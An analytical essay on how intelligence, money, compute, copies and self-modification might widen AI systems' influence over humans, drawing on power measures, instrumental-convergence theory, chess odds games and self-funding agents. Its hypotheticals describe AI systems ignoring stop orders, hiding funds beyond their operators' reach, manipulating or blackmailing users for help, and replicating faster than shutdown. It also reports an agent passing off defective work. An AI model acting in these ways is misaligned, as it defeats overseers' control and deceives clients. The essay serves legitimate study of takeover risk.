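# How capability, resources, replication and self-modification could together widen the influence gap between AI systems and humans

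## What influence is and how a gap in influence can be measured

According to one argument about advanced AI, a system's influence depends less on its intelligence alone than on what accompanies it: money, computing power, copies of itself, the ability to improve itself, and authority that institutions grant. If each of these helps to bring in more of the others, the gap between what AI systems and people can bring about might grow steeply. Judging that claim requires an account of what influence is and how to measure a gap in it.

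Most current AI systems are built around a model, a program that uses a very long list of numbers, called weights, to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training sets the weights, and anyone with a copy of them and suitable machines can run the model. The processing power of those machines is usually called compute. An agent is a model inside software that lets it act. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes an arrangement in which a user states an objective in ordinary language, the model draws up a plan, and the surrounding software carries out the plan, with updates as results come back from the environment.

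A company could run the same model in two settings. In a chat window, the model answers a manager's questions about which servers to rent. Its answers reach only the manager, who may ignore them. In the other setting, the model has the same weights and the same ability to reason, but it runs as an agent with a budget of $50,000, login details for the company's machines and permission to sign contracts. It can rent the servers itself, start programs on them and drop a supplier.

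The word "powerful" can mean several things, which this contrast helps separate. *Capability* is how well a system performs cognitive tasks when it has what it needs to attempt them, and it is equal in the two settings. *Access* is the set of actions a system is able and permitted to take in the world, such as running code, spending money or giving orders. *Resources* are the money, computing power, energy, data and equipment a system can direct. A *coupling* is a link through which a system's capability brings it resources, copies, improvements or access, which in turn increase what it can do. For example, there is a coupling if the agent earns more than it costs to run and spends the surplus on compute that lets it earn still more. *Influence* is the range of outcomes a party can reliably bring about, including against the wishes of others. The *influence gap* is the difference (or, where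 stated, the ratio) between the influence of AI systems and that of humans. How much influence capability gives a system without access is an empirical question.

### Power over others

The clause about the wishes of others has a long history. The sociologist Max Weber, in a passage that the website Who Rules America quotes, defined power as the chance of people to realize their own will "even against the resistance of others". In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl quantified a similar idea. On his account, A has power over B to the extent that A gets B to do something B would not otherwise do. A policeman who diverts traffic down a side street has power over the drivers, but a bystander who "commands" them to keep to the right has none, because they would have done so anyway.

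Dahl's measure compares two probabilities. Let p1 be the probability that B responds in a certain way if A acts, and p2 the probability of the same response if A does not act. The amount of A's power is then

M = p1 − p2.

His example is a student who has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request doesn't change that chance, so M is 0. A threat to fail the student raises it to 99 in 100, so M is 0.98. M is 1 when A always gets a response that would otherwise never happen. It is negative when A's efforts backfire, as when a father asks his son to stay and mow the lawn and the son goes swimming because he was asked.

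Dahl confined the relation to people and human groups, but the arithmetic does not require this, and he points out that M does not depend on what A intends. We can therefore try it on the two settings above. Suppose, with invented figures, that a supplier delivers twenty servers with probability 0.95 if an order arrives and 0.05 if none does. The agent, which can place the order, has an M of 0.90. In the chat window, the model can only recommend the order. If the manager follows the advice half the time and would never order without it, delivery has a probability of 0.50 after a recommendation, and M is 0.45. The chat model also has influence, but only through a manager who can refuse.

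Dahl also separates the base of power, meaning everything an actor could exploit, from the means of exploiting it. The base is "inert" by itself, and one actor has no power over another if there is no connection between them. Resources and access therefore need separate names, because a budget the agent has no permission to spend is part of the base, but the agent has no means of using it.

This measure cannot always show who has more power. Dahl could get each of ten students to come to a Friday afternoon examination, and the New Haven police could stop about half the drivers near his office from overstaying the parking limit. He thought one could say who had more power only by treating students and drivers as comparable, because no valid formula combines the kind of response, the number of people who respond and the change in probability into one scale. Anyone who claims that AI systems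 have more influence than humans therefore needs to specify over whom and in what matters.

Measuring influence by how often outcomes match an actor's choices can also mislead. Dahl and two colleagues once ranked 34 United States senators by how closely the Senate's decisions matched their votes. A senator with no position of his own who guessed the winning side and joined it would have ranked near the top. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon. It applies to AI systems too, because a good forecaster's choices will agree with events it did nothing to cause.

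### Room to act

Dahl's measure requires a particular B and a particular response. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire, looked for a measure that would apply to any agent in any surroundings. They began with the observation that a bacterium has more options when there is sugar around it, a chimpanzee when it ranks high in its group, and a person when they have money in the bank. Players of the board game Othello had similarly learned to value "mobility", the number of moves open to them.

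Counting moves is too crude, because different moves can have the same result and one move can have several. So Klyubin and colleagues treated the agent as the sender of a message and its surroundings as the line that carries it. Empowerment is the largest amount of information that the agent's actions, A, can carry into what its sensors register some steps later, S:

E = max I(A; S).

Here, I is mutual information, the average number of bits that knowing S gives about A, and the maximum is taken across all probability distributions over the agent's actions. E is zero if the agent's actions make no difference that it can detect.

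When every action has one certain result, the information equals the uncertainty about S before the agent acts, which is greatest when the agent makes all reachable states equally likely. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013), a later introduction to the field, shows that this maximum is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states within reach. An agent that can reliably reach 8 distinct states has log2 8 = 3 bits. An agent with 8 commands that lead in pairs to the same outcome can reach only 4 states, so it has 2 bits. Unreliability lowers the value more than one might expect. A switch between two states is worth 1 bit if it always works, but only about 0.53 bits if it goes the wrong way one time in ten.

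Empowerment is useful for comparing a model in a chat window with one running as an agent because it measures what a system could do, whether or not it ever does it. It also depends on the system's environment. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) explicitly treats it as a property of the interface between the two, so the same weights can have different empowerment values behind different interfaces.

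A chat model that can print any sequence of 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 can produce 50,000^100 different screens, or about 1,560 bits. An agent that can do eight different things to a company's servers has 3 bits. Taken literally, the measure gives the chat model a value more than five hundred times higher than the agent's, which is absurd if the company's servers are what one cares about.

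Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) make this objection precise in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. They prove that a setting can offer unlimited empowerment over things that are worthless for every goal on a list, while a setting that serves those goals far better scores lower. They also examine an alternative measure, developed earlier by Heitzig and a colleague, that starts from the list of goals. For each goal, one estimates the probability that the party would attain it if it tried and raises that probability to a power of at least 1 (a higher power penalizes unreliable success more). One then adds the results and takes the base-2 logarithm. Certain success at eight goals gives 3, as before, while a 50% chance of success at each, with the probabilities squared, gives 1. In simulated random environments, the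 measures they compared were correlated but agreed on the best state about half the time. A figure in bits therefore means little unless one specifies which outcomes count.

### Difference and ratio

If an AI system can reach 8 outcomes on an agreed list and a human group can reach 4, the gap is 4 as a difference and 2 as a ratio. If both numbers then double, to 16 and 8, the difference grows to 8 but the ratio is still 2. Both "the gap has doubled" and "the gap has not changed" are therefore correct, depending on the measure. In bits, even the difference stays the same, at 1 bit, because a logarithm turns ratios into differences.

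| | States within reach (AI system, humans) | Difference in states | Ratio of states | Difference in bits | Ratio of bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8 and 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Both double their states | 16 and 8 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Both double their bits | 64 and 16 | 48 | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |

In the middle row, the gap grows, holds steady or shrinks depending on the column. A claim that the gap will "rise steeply" is meaningless without a unit of measurement.

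Which column to prefer depends on whether the two sides are competing. In an auction or a war, the outcome depends on how much one side has relative to the other, so a ratio is the natural choice. For a task with a fixed threshold, such as producing enough of a vaccine for everyone, a party's success depends on its absolute level and hardly at all on its rival's. One party's gain also need not be another's loss. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could have any topping by asking, which gives each complete power over the order. He adds that power must be at least partly rivalrous once people want different things and will not give way, since one party then gets its way only if the others cannot stop it. The gap can therefore widen while human influence rises or because it falls, and human influence has to be tracked separately to tell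 which is happening.

### Influence of a system and influence through it

A trading program that buys and sells shares for an investment firm moves prices, so by Dahl's measure it has influence over the market, regardless of intent. One of Dahl's examples suggests how to find out whether this influence is the program's or the firm's. In it, the president of the XYZ Corporation announces policies, and the top officials comply at once, but the head of the sales department had proposed every one of those policies to the president beforehand. Attributing influence therefore requires looking at what shaped an order before it was given.

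For the trading program, this means changing what the firm wants and watching what happens. Suppose the firm tells the program to sell its oil shares, and the program does so with probability 0.99. Without the order, it would have sold them that day with probability 0.02. The firm's power over the program is therefore 0.97, and the program's effect on the market is the firm's influence, exercised through a tool. Now suppose the program keeps trading after an order to stop and moves profits into an account the firm cannot reach. Outcomes then depend on something in the program that the firm did not choose and cannot override. A fault could have the same effect once, but it becomes a poor explanation if the program gets around one obstacle after another, always towards the same result. A system's "own ends" are the outcomes it steers towards when its instructions point elsewhere, whether or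 not it has feelings or consciousness.

The hard case is in between, when the program proposes every trade and a manager approves them all unread. Nobody has disobeyed, and the manager formally decides, but the manager is now in the same position as the president of XYZ. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues mention the worry that human control can erode through many such transfers, each unremarkable by itself. The influence people have through a system also matters in its own right, since those who control AI systems could gain far more influence than everyone else without any system acting for itself.

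### Why a system might seek resources

An AI system could pursue money or compute even if nobody designed it to. According to the thesis of instrumental convergence, some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final aim, so agents with very different goals will tend to share them. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources "unless explicitly counteracted". The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its standard wording in 2012, writing that certain things make an agent more likely to attain its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

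*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalises part of this. It models the world as a set of states with moves between them, and a goal as a reward attached to each state. Suppose a move to the left leads to one final state, and a move to the right leads to a choice of two. If the three rewards are random draws from the same distribution, the highest is on the right two times in three. The general proof relies on symmetry. Swapping the rewards of the left-hand state and a counterpart on the right turns any assignment of rewards that favours the left into one that favours the right, so at least as many assignments favour the right as the left. Shutdown is a final state with no options beyond it, and for most rewards the best long-run policy avoids it.

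Their measure of power is, roughly, the average reward an agent can secure across many possible goals. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, one available final state gives 1/2 and two give 2/3. By the same calculation, four give 4/5 and eight give 8/9. Going from four options to eight adds less than 0.09, so on these assumptions the incentive to gain more options weakens as their number grows, and a modest drawback or risk could outweigh it.

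The theorems concern agents that act optimally in worlds with a finite number of states and can always see which state they are in. Turner and colleagues note that trained systems rarely act optimally, and that their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. Developers also do not choose goals at random. Tarsney cites two sceptical philosophers. Gallow accepts some convergent goals but does not think power is among them, and Thorstad argues that the formal results do not strongly support fears of catastrophe. Tarsney himself concludes that the thesis has some truth but may predict little, because without knowing an agent's goals one often cannot say which of two positions gives it more power. An agent that finds most outcomes acceptable wants protection from the few bad ones, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance at the few good ones.

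Tarsney makes an exception for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, which would tempt almost any goal-directed agent unless the drawbacks were serious or the agent's prospects were already good. How well instrumental convergence predicts a given system's behavior therefore depends on the size of the influence gap. It predicts little when there are many rivals and none can hope to dominate, and it would predict more if one system drew far ahead.

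An AI system's influence can grow even if the system has no tendency to seek anything. A firm may buy more compute for it, run more copies of it and widen its permissions because the firm profits. A system strongly disposed to gather resources, however, may have no way to get them. An argument that influence can grow therefore has to identify ways this could happen. Whether a system would pursue them unprompted depends on the goals it has after training, which requires separate evidence.

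## How far intelligence goes without resources or access

Many writers on AI define intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave that definition in conversation, the other person asked whether it made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel accepts the objection in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026) and adds that, by that definition, Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived.

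Under a narrower definition of intelligence, such as skill with abstract concepts, the most powerful people are not the most intelligent. Patel argues that power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the American government as legitimate, and that government gives its president authority. A president who leaves office is as intelligent as before but can no longer command the armed forces.

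Patel's other example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty. Britain had many people like him in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and it built a global empire. Intelligence may therefore do more for a group than for the person who has it. Patel grants that a digital mind could have a politician's skills and drives, but doubts that training on tasks such as coding does much to produce them. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, which he thinks is more likely than a single AI outthinking the world.

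These examples are weaker evidence than they look. Power depends on many traits, including charisma and appetite for risk, so the most powerful person will rarely rank first on any one of them, even if each matters a great deal. One reader of Patel made the point by asking whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Differences in intelligence among humans may also be too small to show what a much larger difference would do.

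Another reader, replying to Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that power is collective but draws the opposite conclusion. The reply imagines thousands of copies of one very capable system, identical except for their immediate context, all pursuing the same goals. Among humans, a gifted physicist may understand little about politics, and a head of government may not know what physics makes possible. Each copy could understand both. This answers Patel's argument about cooperation, provided the copies really do share goals when they have different instructions. It does not answer the argument about authority, because even copies that trust one another cannot sign a contract or command an army unless people let them.

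### Getting access by asking for it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a sufficiently intelligent system would find its own way to resources. They use "intelligence" more broadly than Patel does. *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, part of the book's online supplement, applies the word to whatever lets a machine predict and steer the world. Stalin's talent for party politics would count, so part of the disagreement with Patel is about what the word means. The rest is about whether such talents could win access for a system that starts with almost none.

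*How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, from the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI able to talk to users could get help by paying, blackmailing, tricking or simply asking them. It cites crime bosses who ran their empires from prison, and users who protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, although the model had not tried to recruit them. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) includes the book's example of Truth Terminal, a language model with an account on X that asked its audience for money to hire a server and ended up with more than $50 million in cryptocurrency.

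All of these cases began with some access. The crime bosses had organizations before they went to prison, OpenAI had made GPT-4o available to a large public, and somebody gave Truth Terminal its account. The cases are good evidence that a little access can lead to more, but much weaker evidence that a system could overcome determined opposition. According to a review in Lawfare, the book leaves open whether a hostile AI would succeed.

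### A genius in a sealed room

Suppose a genius sits in a sealed room and can only send out text. If nobody reads the text, the genius has no influence, and being cleverer will not help. Yudkowsky and Soares agree in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, where they describe burying an AI's computers under a dozen meters of concrete, which would make the AI safe and useless.

They then allow the AI one reader, Alice, through whom its owners hope to obtain miraculous new technology. Alice will have to do many things she does not fully understand, and at that point the AI can act in the physical world through her. The argument does not require the AI to manipulate her, because her employers want the technology and can get it only by acting on the AI's text.

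How much the genius can accomplish depends on what Alice has and what she can check. She can check a mathematical proof line by line without equipment. But she can do little with a recipe for a drug unless she has a laboratory, and she also needs a regulator's permission to test the drug on patients. Patel's point applies here too, because Alice contributes her standing with other people as well as her hands. If her colleagues stop trusting her, the genius loses access while remaining just as intelligent.

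An AI system's chance of finding someone to help it also depends on how many people read its messages. Suppose, with invented figures, that each reader independently has a 1 in 100 chance of doing what a message asks. With 100 readers, the chance that at least one complies is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With 1,000 readers, it exceeds 99.99%. A system ten times as persuasive but with only one reader has a 10% chance. A mediocre persuader on a public chat service may therefore do better than a brilliant one with a single reader. But if each reader also has a 1 in 100 chance of reporting the message, the chance of at least one report from 1,000 readers also exceeds 99.99%. A large audience helps most when the request looks harmless or nobody can act on a report.

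### What more thinking cannot speed up

Even a genius with willing helpers has to wait for things to happen. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, considers this problem for a very favorable case. He imagines a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and able to do anything a person can do remotely through a computer. It runs as millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He borrows a question from economics, asking how much extra intelligence helps with a given task, and how soon. It may help little if something else is in short supply, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots.

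Amodei lists five things that limit the answer:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another because each depends on the last.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and being smarter might not help much until someone builds a bigger accelerator.
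- **Complexity.** In a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting one another, tiny errors grow so fast that even a very powerful AI could predict only slightly further ahead than people can now.
- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and governments slow things down. Clinical trials have legal requirements, and Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power and supersonic flight.
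- **Physical law.** Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

The limits differ in strength. Amodei assumes that an AI with good values would respect laws and avoid harming people. Human constraints would restrain a system without those values only as far as people could enforce them. Complexity may limit manipulation as well as science. *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay on the limits of prediction, argues that there is a limit to how well any mind could predict the behavior of a human brain. But a manipulator that can make many attempts often doesn't need precise predictions.

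Amodei also expects most of the limits to loosen with time. Intelligence could help build a particle accelerator, or find a way to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals. He estimates that more talented researchers could speed up the discovery of biology's most important tools tenfold or more. One of his reasons is the history of CRISPR, a gene-editing technique based on part of the bacterial immune system. Scientists had known about that part since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to think of using it to edit genes.

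Yudkowsky and Soares accept that experiments would become a bottleneck. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* compares the problem to a three-hour shopping trip with two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times faster cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip is only 2.5 times faster, and no vehicle could make it more than three times faster. They reply that a better thinker can also reduce the time spent on experiments (the hour in the shop) by extracting more from old data, running tests in parallel or designing something that works whichever theory is true. Their historical example, the Human Genome Project, finished only two years (13%) ahead of its fifteen-year schedule, although most of the mapping took place in the last two years with improved methods.

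A commenter in *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong discussion of Amodei's essay, asks how anyone could be confident that there is no way around most of these bottlenecks, given more intellectual labor than civilization has ever spent on any topic. This is a fair challenge to the claim that the limits are permanent. But a way around them might still take a long time to find, and in a conflict the side with fewer resources may not have long.

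### Putting a number on the disagreement

Economists use a formula called a production function of constant elasticity of substitution to describe how far one input can make up for a shortage of another. Let I be intelligence, X access (including the resources that come with it) and Y the resulting influence. If the two inputs have equal weight,

Y = (½ I^ρ + ½ X^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The number ρ determines how easily one input replaces the other. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). When σ is large, plenty of one input makes up for a lack of the other. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and the scarce one caps output.

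Suppose both inputs start at 1, so that Y is also 1, and intelligence then rises a millionfold while access stays fixed. If σ is 1, the formula becomes the geometric mean, and influence rises to √(1,000,000 × 1) = 1,000. If σ is ½, it becomes the harmonic mean:

Y = 2 / (1/1,000,000 + 1/1) = 1.999998.

Influence has almost doubled, and even infinite intelligence would raise it only to 2. For any σ below 1, more intelligence cannot raise influence above 2^(σ/(1 − σ)).

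| Elasticity σ | Influence after a millionfold rise in intelligence | Ceiling with access fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (harmonic mean) | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 88 | 512 |
| 1 (geometric mean) | 1,000 | none |
| 1.25 | 42,000 | none |
| Infinite (arithmetic mean) | 500,000 | none |

Changing the elasticity from 0.9 to 1.25 changes the result almost 500-fold. So two people who agree about nearly everything else could still reach opposite conclusions about whether a highly intelligent system with little access is dangerous.

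Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, apply this kind of function to the whole economy. They divide production into a physical part and an intelligence part, and argue that the two are complements. For example, AI could improve a school's teaching materials, but many pupils would still need a teacher in a classroom. In their main scenario, the benefit of further AI levels off if physical production is fixed. If the two parts are substitutes instead, output keeps growing.

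Kording and Marinescu borrow their elasticity of substitution from estimates for labor and capital in manufacturing, so it is a guess when applied to intelligence and physical production, and a more speculative one when applied to influence. It may also change, since they note that technology could gradually turn physical tasks into virtual ones, making intelligence a better substitute. Persuasion's *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* is pessimistic about such substitution, arguing that a smart machine might design a better mousetrap but does not control the materials needed to make one.

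Yudkowsky and Soares could accept a low elasticity and still reject the conclusion, because they deny that access would stay fixed. If the millionfold rise in intelligence also brought a hundredfold rise in access, the harmonic mean would be 2/(0.000001 + 0.01), or almost 200, compared with about 2 if access stayed fixed. The dispute is therefore about how well intelligence substitutes for access and how much access it can obtain. Both are hard to estimate without a clear unit of intelligence. Amodei's millions of copies would do millions of times as much thinking as one copy, which is different from being a million times as clever, but the formula does not distinguish the two.

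### Chess games at odds

Chess can be used to measure how much material an advantage in skill is worth. In an uneven match, the stronger player can give "odds" by starting without one or more pieces. Elo ratings estimate the difference in skill. A player rated D points below an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)) per game, counting a draw as half a point.

The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (2023), played Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, with some of its pieces removed. Titotal's rating was about 1100 and Stockfish 14's was 3549, which under the Elo formula gives the human 1 chance in 1.3 million in an even game. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won about nine games in ten. When it started without its two bishops, each side won two games. When it was missing only a rook, titotal lost about 20 games before drawing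 one and needed about 30 more to win one.

At queen odds, where Stockfish starts without its queen, titotal simply traded pieces. On the usual scale, a queen is worth 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, so titotal began with 39 points against 30. Trading all the bishops and knights left 27 against 18, which raised titotal's advantage from 30% to 50% and removed most of the pieces Stockfish could use to set traps. titotal concluded that for any level of intelligence, some disadvantage in resources is too great to overcome.

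That conclusion still holds, but skill can now make up for a much larger material handicap. Stockfish looks for the best move against an opponent who replies well, which is a poor approach for a player who is losing and needs the other side to make mistakes. Volunteers built versions of another program, Leela Chess Zero, for playing at odds. They began with a setting that makes the program treat its opponent as weaker, then trained networks for particular handicaps, which were much stronger, according to *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*. The chess grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains that, at odds, finding the best moves matters much less than keeping up the tension, even if that means giving up another pawn or two.

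Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess, lost a match to Leela by 14 to 2 when he had an extra knight and another by 9.5 to 4.5 when he had an extra rook. He drew a match of even faster games when he had an extra queen.

The newest results come from a challenge that ended in March 2026, in which Leela started each game without its queen and its opponent started without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 games. At three minutes per player for the whole game, Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games. The organizers then allowed an extra second per move. Several grandmasters still failed, and only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's strongest fast players, finished ahead, by 20 to 14. Beating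 Leela took more than 70 moves on average, so the clock was a large part of the difficulty.

Critics of these fast games reasonably object that people make blunders at that speed which they would otherwise avoid (*Queen for Knight challenge*). In a November 2025 tournament described in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), the human players had far more time, 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela played quickly, in up to 12 games at once, on a single graphics processor. Starting without a rook, Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5 against opponents with an average rating of 2166. In each game it lost, its opponent had an accuracy score of at least 97%.

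| What Leela gives up | Human's time | Rating at which a human would score about half |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | 90 minutes + 30 seconds per move | 2600 |
| Rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds per move | 2400 |
| Rook | 3 minutes + 2 seconds per move | 2900 |
| Queen, in return for a knight | 3 minutes + 1 second per move | 2600 |

These figures are approximate, and the fast and slow ratings are not strictly comparable, but time clearly matters. When Leela plays without a rook, giving the human more time lowers Leela's rating by about 500 points. An extra rook is worth more to a player who has time to work out how to use it. Extra pieces are also worth more to stronger players. titotal quotes grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs the Leela bots, as estimating that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to a player of international master strength but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old.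 Resources helped titotal against Stockfish because titotal knew enough chess to exchange pieces.

Intelligence may count for more in a real conflict than it does in chess. The rules of chess are fixed, so the weaker side cannot invent a new weapon, persuade the opponent's pieces to switch sides or hide its own. Both players also know they are playing. As titotal acknowledges, secrecy, new technology and betrayal all tend to favor the more intelligent side, and a system planning to act against people could wait until its position had improved.

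Chess may also overstate how far intelligence goes without resources. Most of the limits on intelligence that Amodei describes are absent from chess. A program can play millions of practice games against itself, it knows the rules exactly, and the board responds at once. Its human opponents play alone and may not use another program, but people facing a dangerous AI could use other AI systems against it. The AI's material disadvantage could also be far greater than a missing queen. In titotal's scenario, it depends on humans for electricity while the world's armed forces oppose it.

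Chess also leaves out authority, because a player's pieces always go where they are sent. In a conflict between people, much of the work is getting soldiers, suppliers and officials to do as they are asked, and odds games provide no evidence of how well an AI system would do this. Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy encourage people to see power as a matter of strategic reasoning.

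## Money and computing power: when an AI system can pay for itself

An AI system has to get its money and computing power from someone. How much these resources add to its influence depends on what it is allowed to do with them and who can take them away.

A model can run on thousands of processors without controlling how they are used. If the company that operates it doubles the number of processors, the model may work faster or reach more people, but it cannot use the extra hardware for anything else. Resources that a system runs on but does not control therefore add to its influence only indirectly.

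A firm can give an AI agent more influence by giving it a budget. An agent with $50,000 to spend on servers can choose between suppliers, and those who want the order have a reason to please it. But the firm sets the limits and can cancel the budget, and the influence belongs to the firm as long as the agent buys what the firm wants.

Software cannot legally own anything, but a system can hold the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet, and whoever has the key can spend the money. In practice, a system "owns" money if it can spend it and nobody else can easily stop it or take the money back. This is the kind of money that most increases a system's ability to act against the wishes of others. An agent can turn part of its budget into its own money by moving it to a wallet whose key nobody else has, much as the trading program moved profits out of its firm's reach.

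### The self-sovereign agent

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, use that name for an AI system that pays for its own operation and needs no person to keep it going. It would have four properties:

- **Operational independence.** It performs tasks, runs programs and deals with online services without a person supervising in real time.
- **Resource autonomy.** It acquires, manages and spends enough money and compute to keep running without a fixed human sponsor.
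- **Persistence.** It can move to other machines or start again there, so no single party can easily shut it down.
- **Adaptive capability.** It changes its behavior, strategies or tools when conditions change.

The paper divides the path from ordinary agents to such a system into four levels.

| Level | What the agent can do | How people could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carries out long tasks with accounts and compute that a sponsor supplies | End the program or cancel its logins |
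| 2. Self-funding | Holds money and covers its own costs | Shut down its host or its account, whatever its balance |
| 3. Replicating | Starts copies on other machines and passes on its keys and memory | Remove copies faster than new ones appear |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also revises its own strategies, tools and code, and tests the changes | No single organization can |

Qu and colleagues assume that the developer chooses the agent's overall aim, such as steady income, and that the agent never rewrites it. They count Truth Terminal, the chatbot with a cryptocurrency fortune, as a partial case. Most agents like it have one source of income, usually issuing joke cryptocurrencies, so a change in one platform's rules could ruin them.

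An agent reaches level 2 when its expected revenue over some period, such as a week, at least covers its costs:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry.

The terms on the right are the costs of inference (running the model), outside tools, rented servers and storage, transaction fees, and failed attempts that the agent has to repeat. Because the left side is an average, an agent can meet the condition and still run out of money in a bad month, so it also needs a reserve.

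If the agent makes copies, someone must decide who keeps the earnings. With independent wallets, each copy keeps everything it earns, and the developer gets neither income nor control. With a shared wallet, the developer profits from all the copies and can stop them by withdrawing the funds. A compromise gives each copy a private wallet and sends the developer a share of any surplus above a threshold. Qu and colleagues expect arrangements that pay the developer to come first. Because a shared wallet works more like a budget than the agent's own money, early self-funding agents might increase their developers' influence more than their own.

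### An illustrative agent

Suppose an agent earns $200 a week and its costs of all five kinds come to $168. Both figures loosely match ones in Qu and colleagues' paper, which come from two different systems. One developer reported that an agent published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 within a week. The company MiniMax reports that running its M2.5 model costs roughly a dollar an hour, or $168 for a week of continuous use.

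The agent has $32 left over each week. If another copy costs $320 to start, each agent can pay for a tenth of a new one every week. A single agent would have to save for ten weeks before making its first copy, but a large group that pools its surplus grows by 10% a week. It doubles in

ln 2 / ln 1.1 ≈ 7.3 weeks.

At that rate, 100 agents would become about 14,000 in a year, if nobody shut any down.

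If competition halves each agent's revenue to $100, each agent loses $68 a week, and a reserve of $320 lasts less than five weeks. An agent would have to cut its costs by 40% to break even, and by about 60% to grow at 10% a week again. Because the original surplus is small compared with revenue and costs, a 16% fall in revenue or a 19% rise in costs would be enough to eliminate it and stop the growth.

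The agents' own growth could cause such a fall. Suppose all 100 do the same kind of work, on which clients spend a total of $20,000 a week. Each new agent takes income from the others, and once there are 119, each earns about $168 a week. Growth then stops unless the agents find other work or lower prices attract more clients.

An agent that only breaks even also gains little influence, because it spends everything it earns on staying in operation.

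### Can AI systems do paid work?

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested this on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, including 3D models, animations, architectural drawings and web apps. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The "automation rate" is the share of projects in which they judge the agent's work at least as good, so that a reasonable client would accept it. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few large projects pull the mean cost up to $632.60.

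The best agent in the 2025 paper had an automation rate of 2.5%. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 held the record at 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of the improvement came from the setup, which gave the newer agents more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticized their drafts until it approved them or the budget ran out.

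To see whether such an agent could make a profit, one can multiply the automation rate by the mean price and compare the result with the spending limit the evaluators set for each project.

| Agent | Automation rate | Expected revenue per attempt | Spending cap per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus (2025) | 2.5% | $16 | $30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $40 | $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $53 | $50 |
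| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $100 | $150 |

If each agent spent its full allowance, Opus 4.8 would roughly break even and the others would lose money. Fable 5 succeeds most often, but it has a larger allowance because it costs more to run. This estimate overstates running costs, since most attempts cost less than the allowance. But it also rests on the optimistic assumptions that clients pay an AI system as much as a person, that expensive projects are no harder than cheap ones, and that finding clients costs nothing. At the median price of $200, Fable 5's expected revenue per attempt would be only $32.

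An agent could earn more by choosing its projects well. In the early tests, successes were concentrated in audio work, image generation, report writing and data retrieval. But an agent also needs to know when its work is good enough to deliver. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge accepted 18.8% of Opus 4.8's projects, while people accepted 8.3%, so a client would have refused at least half of what the judge approved. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom and delivered it with a malformed 3D model, whose defects were noticeable only to someone who opened it.

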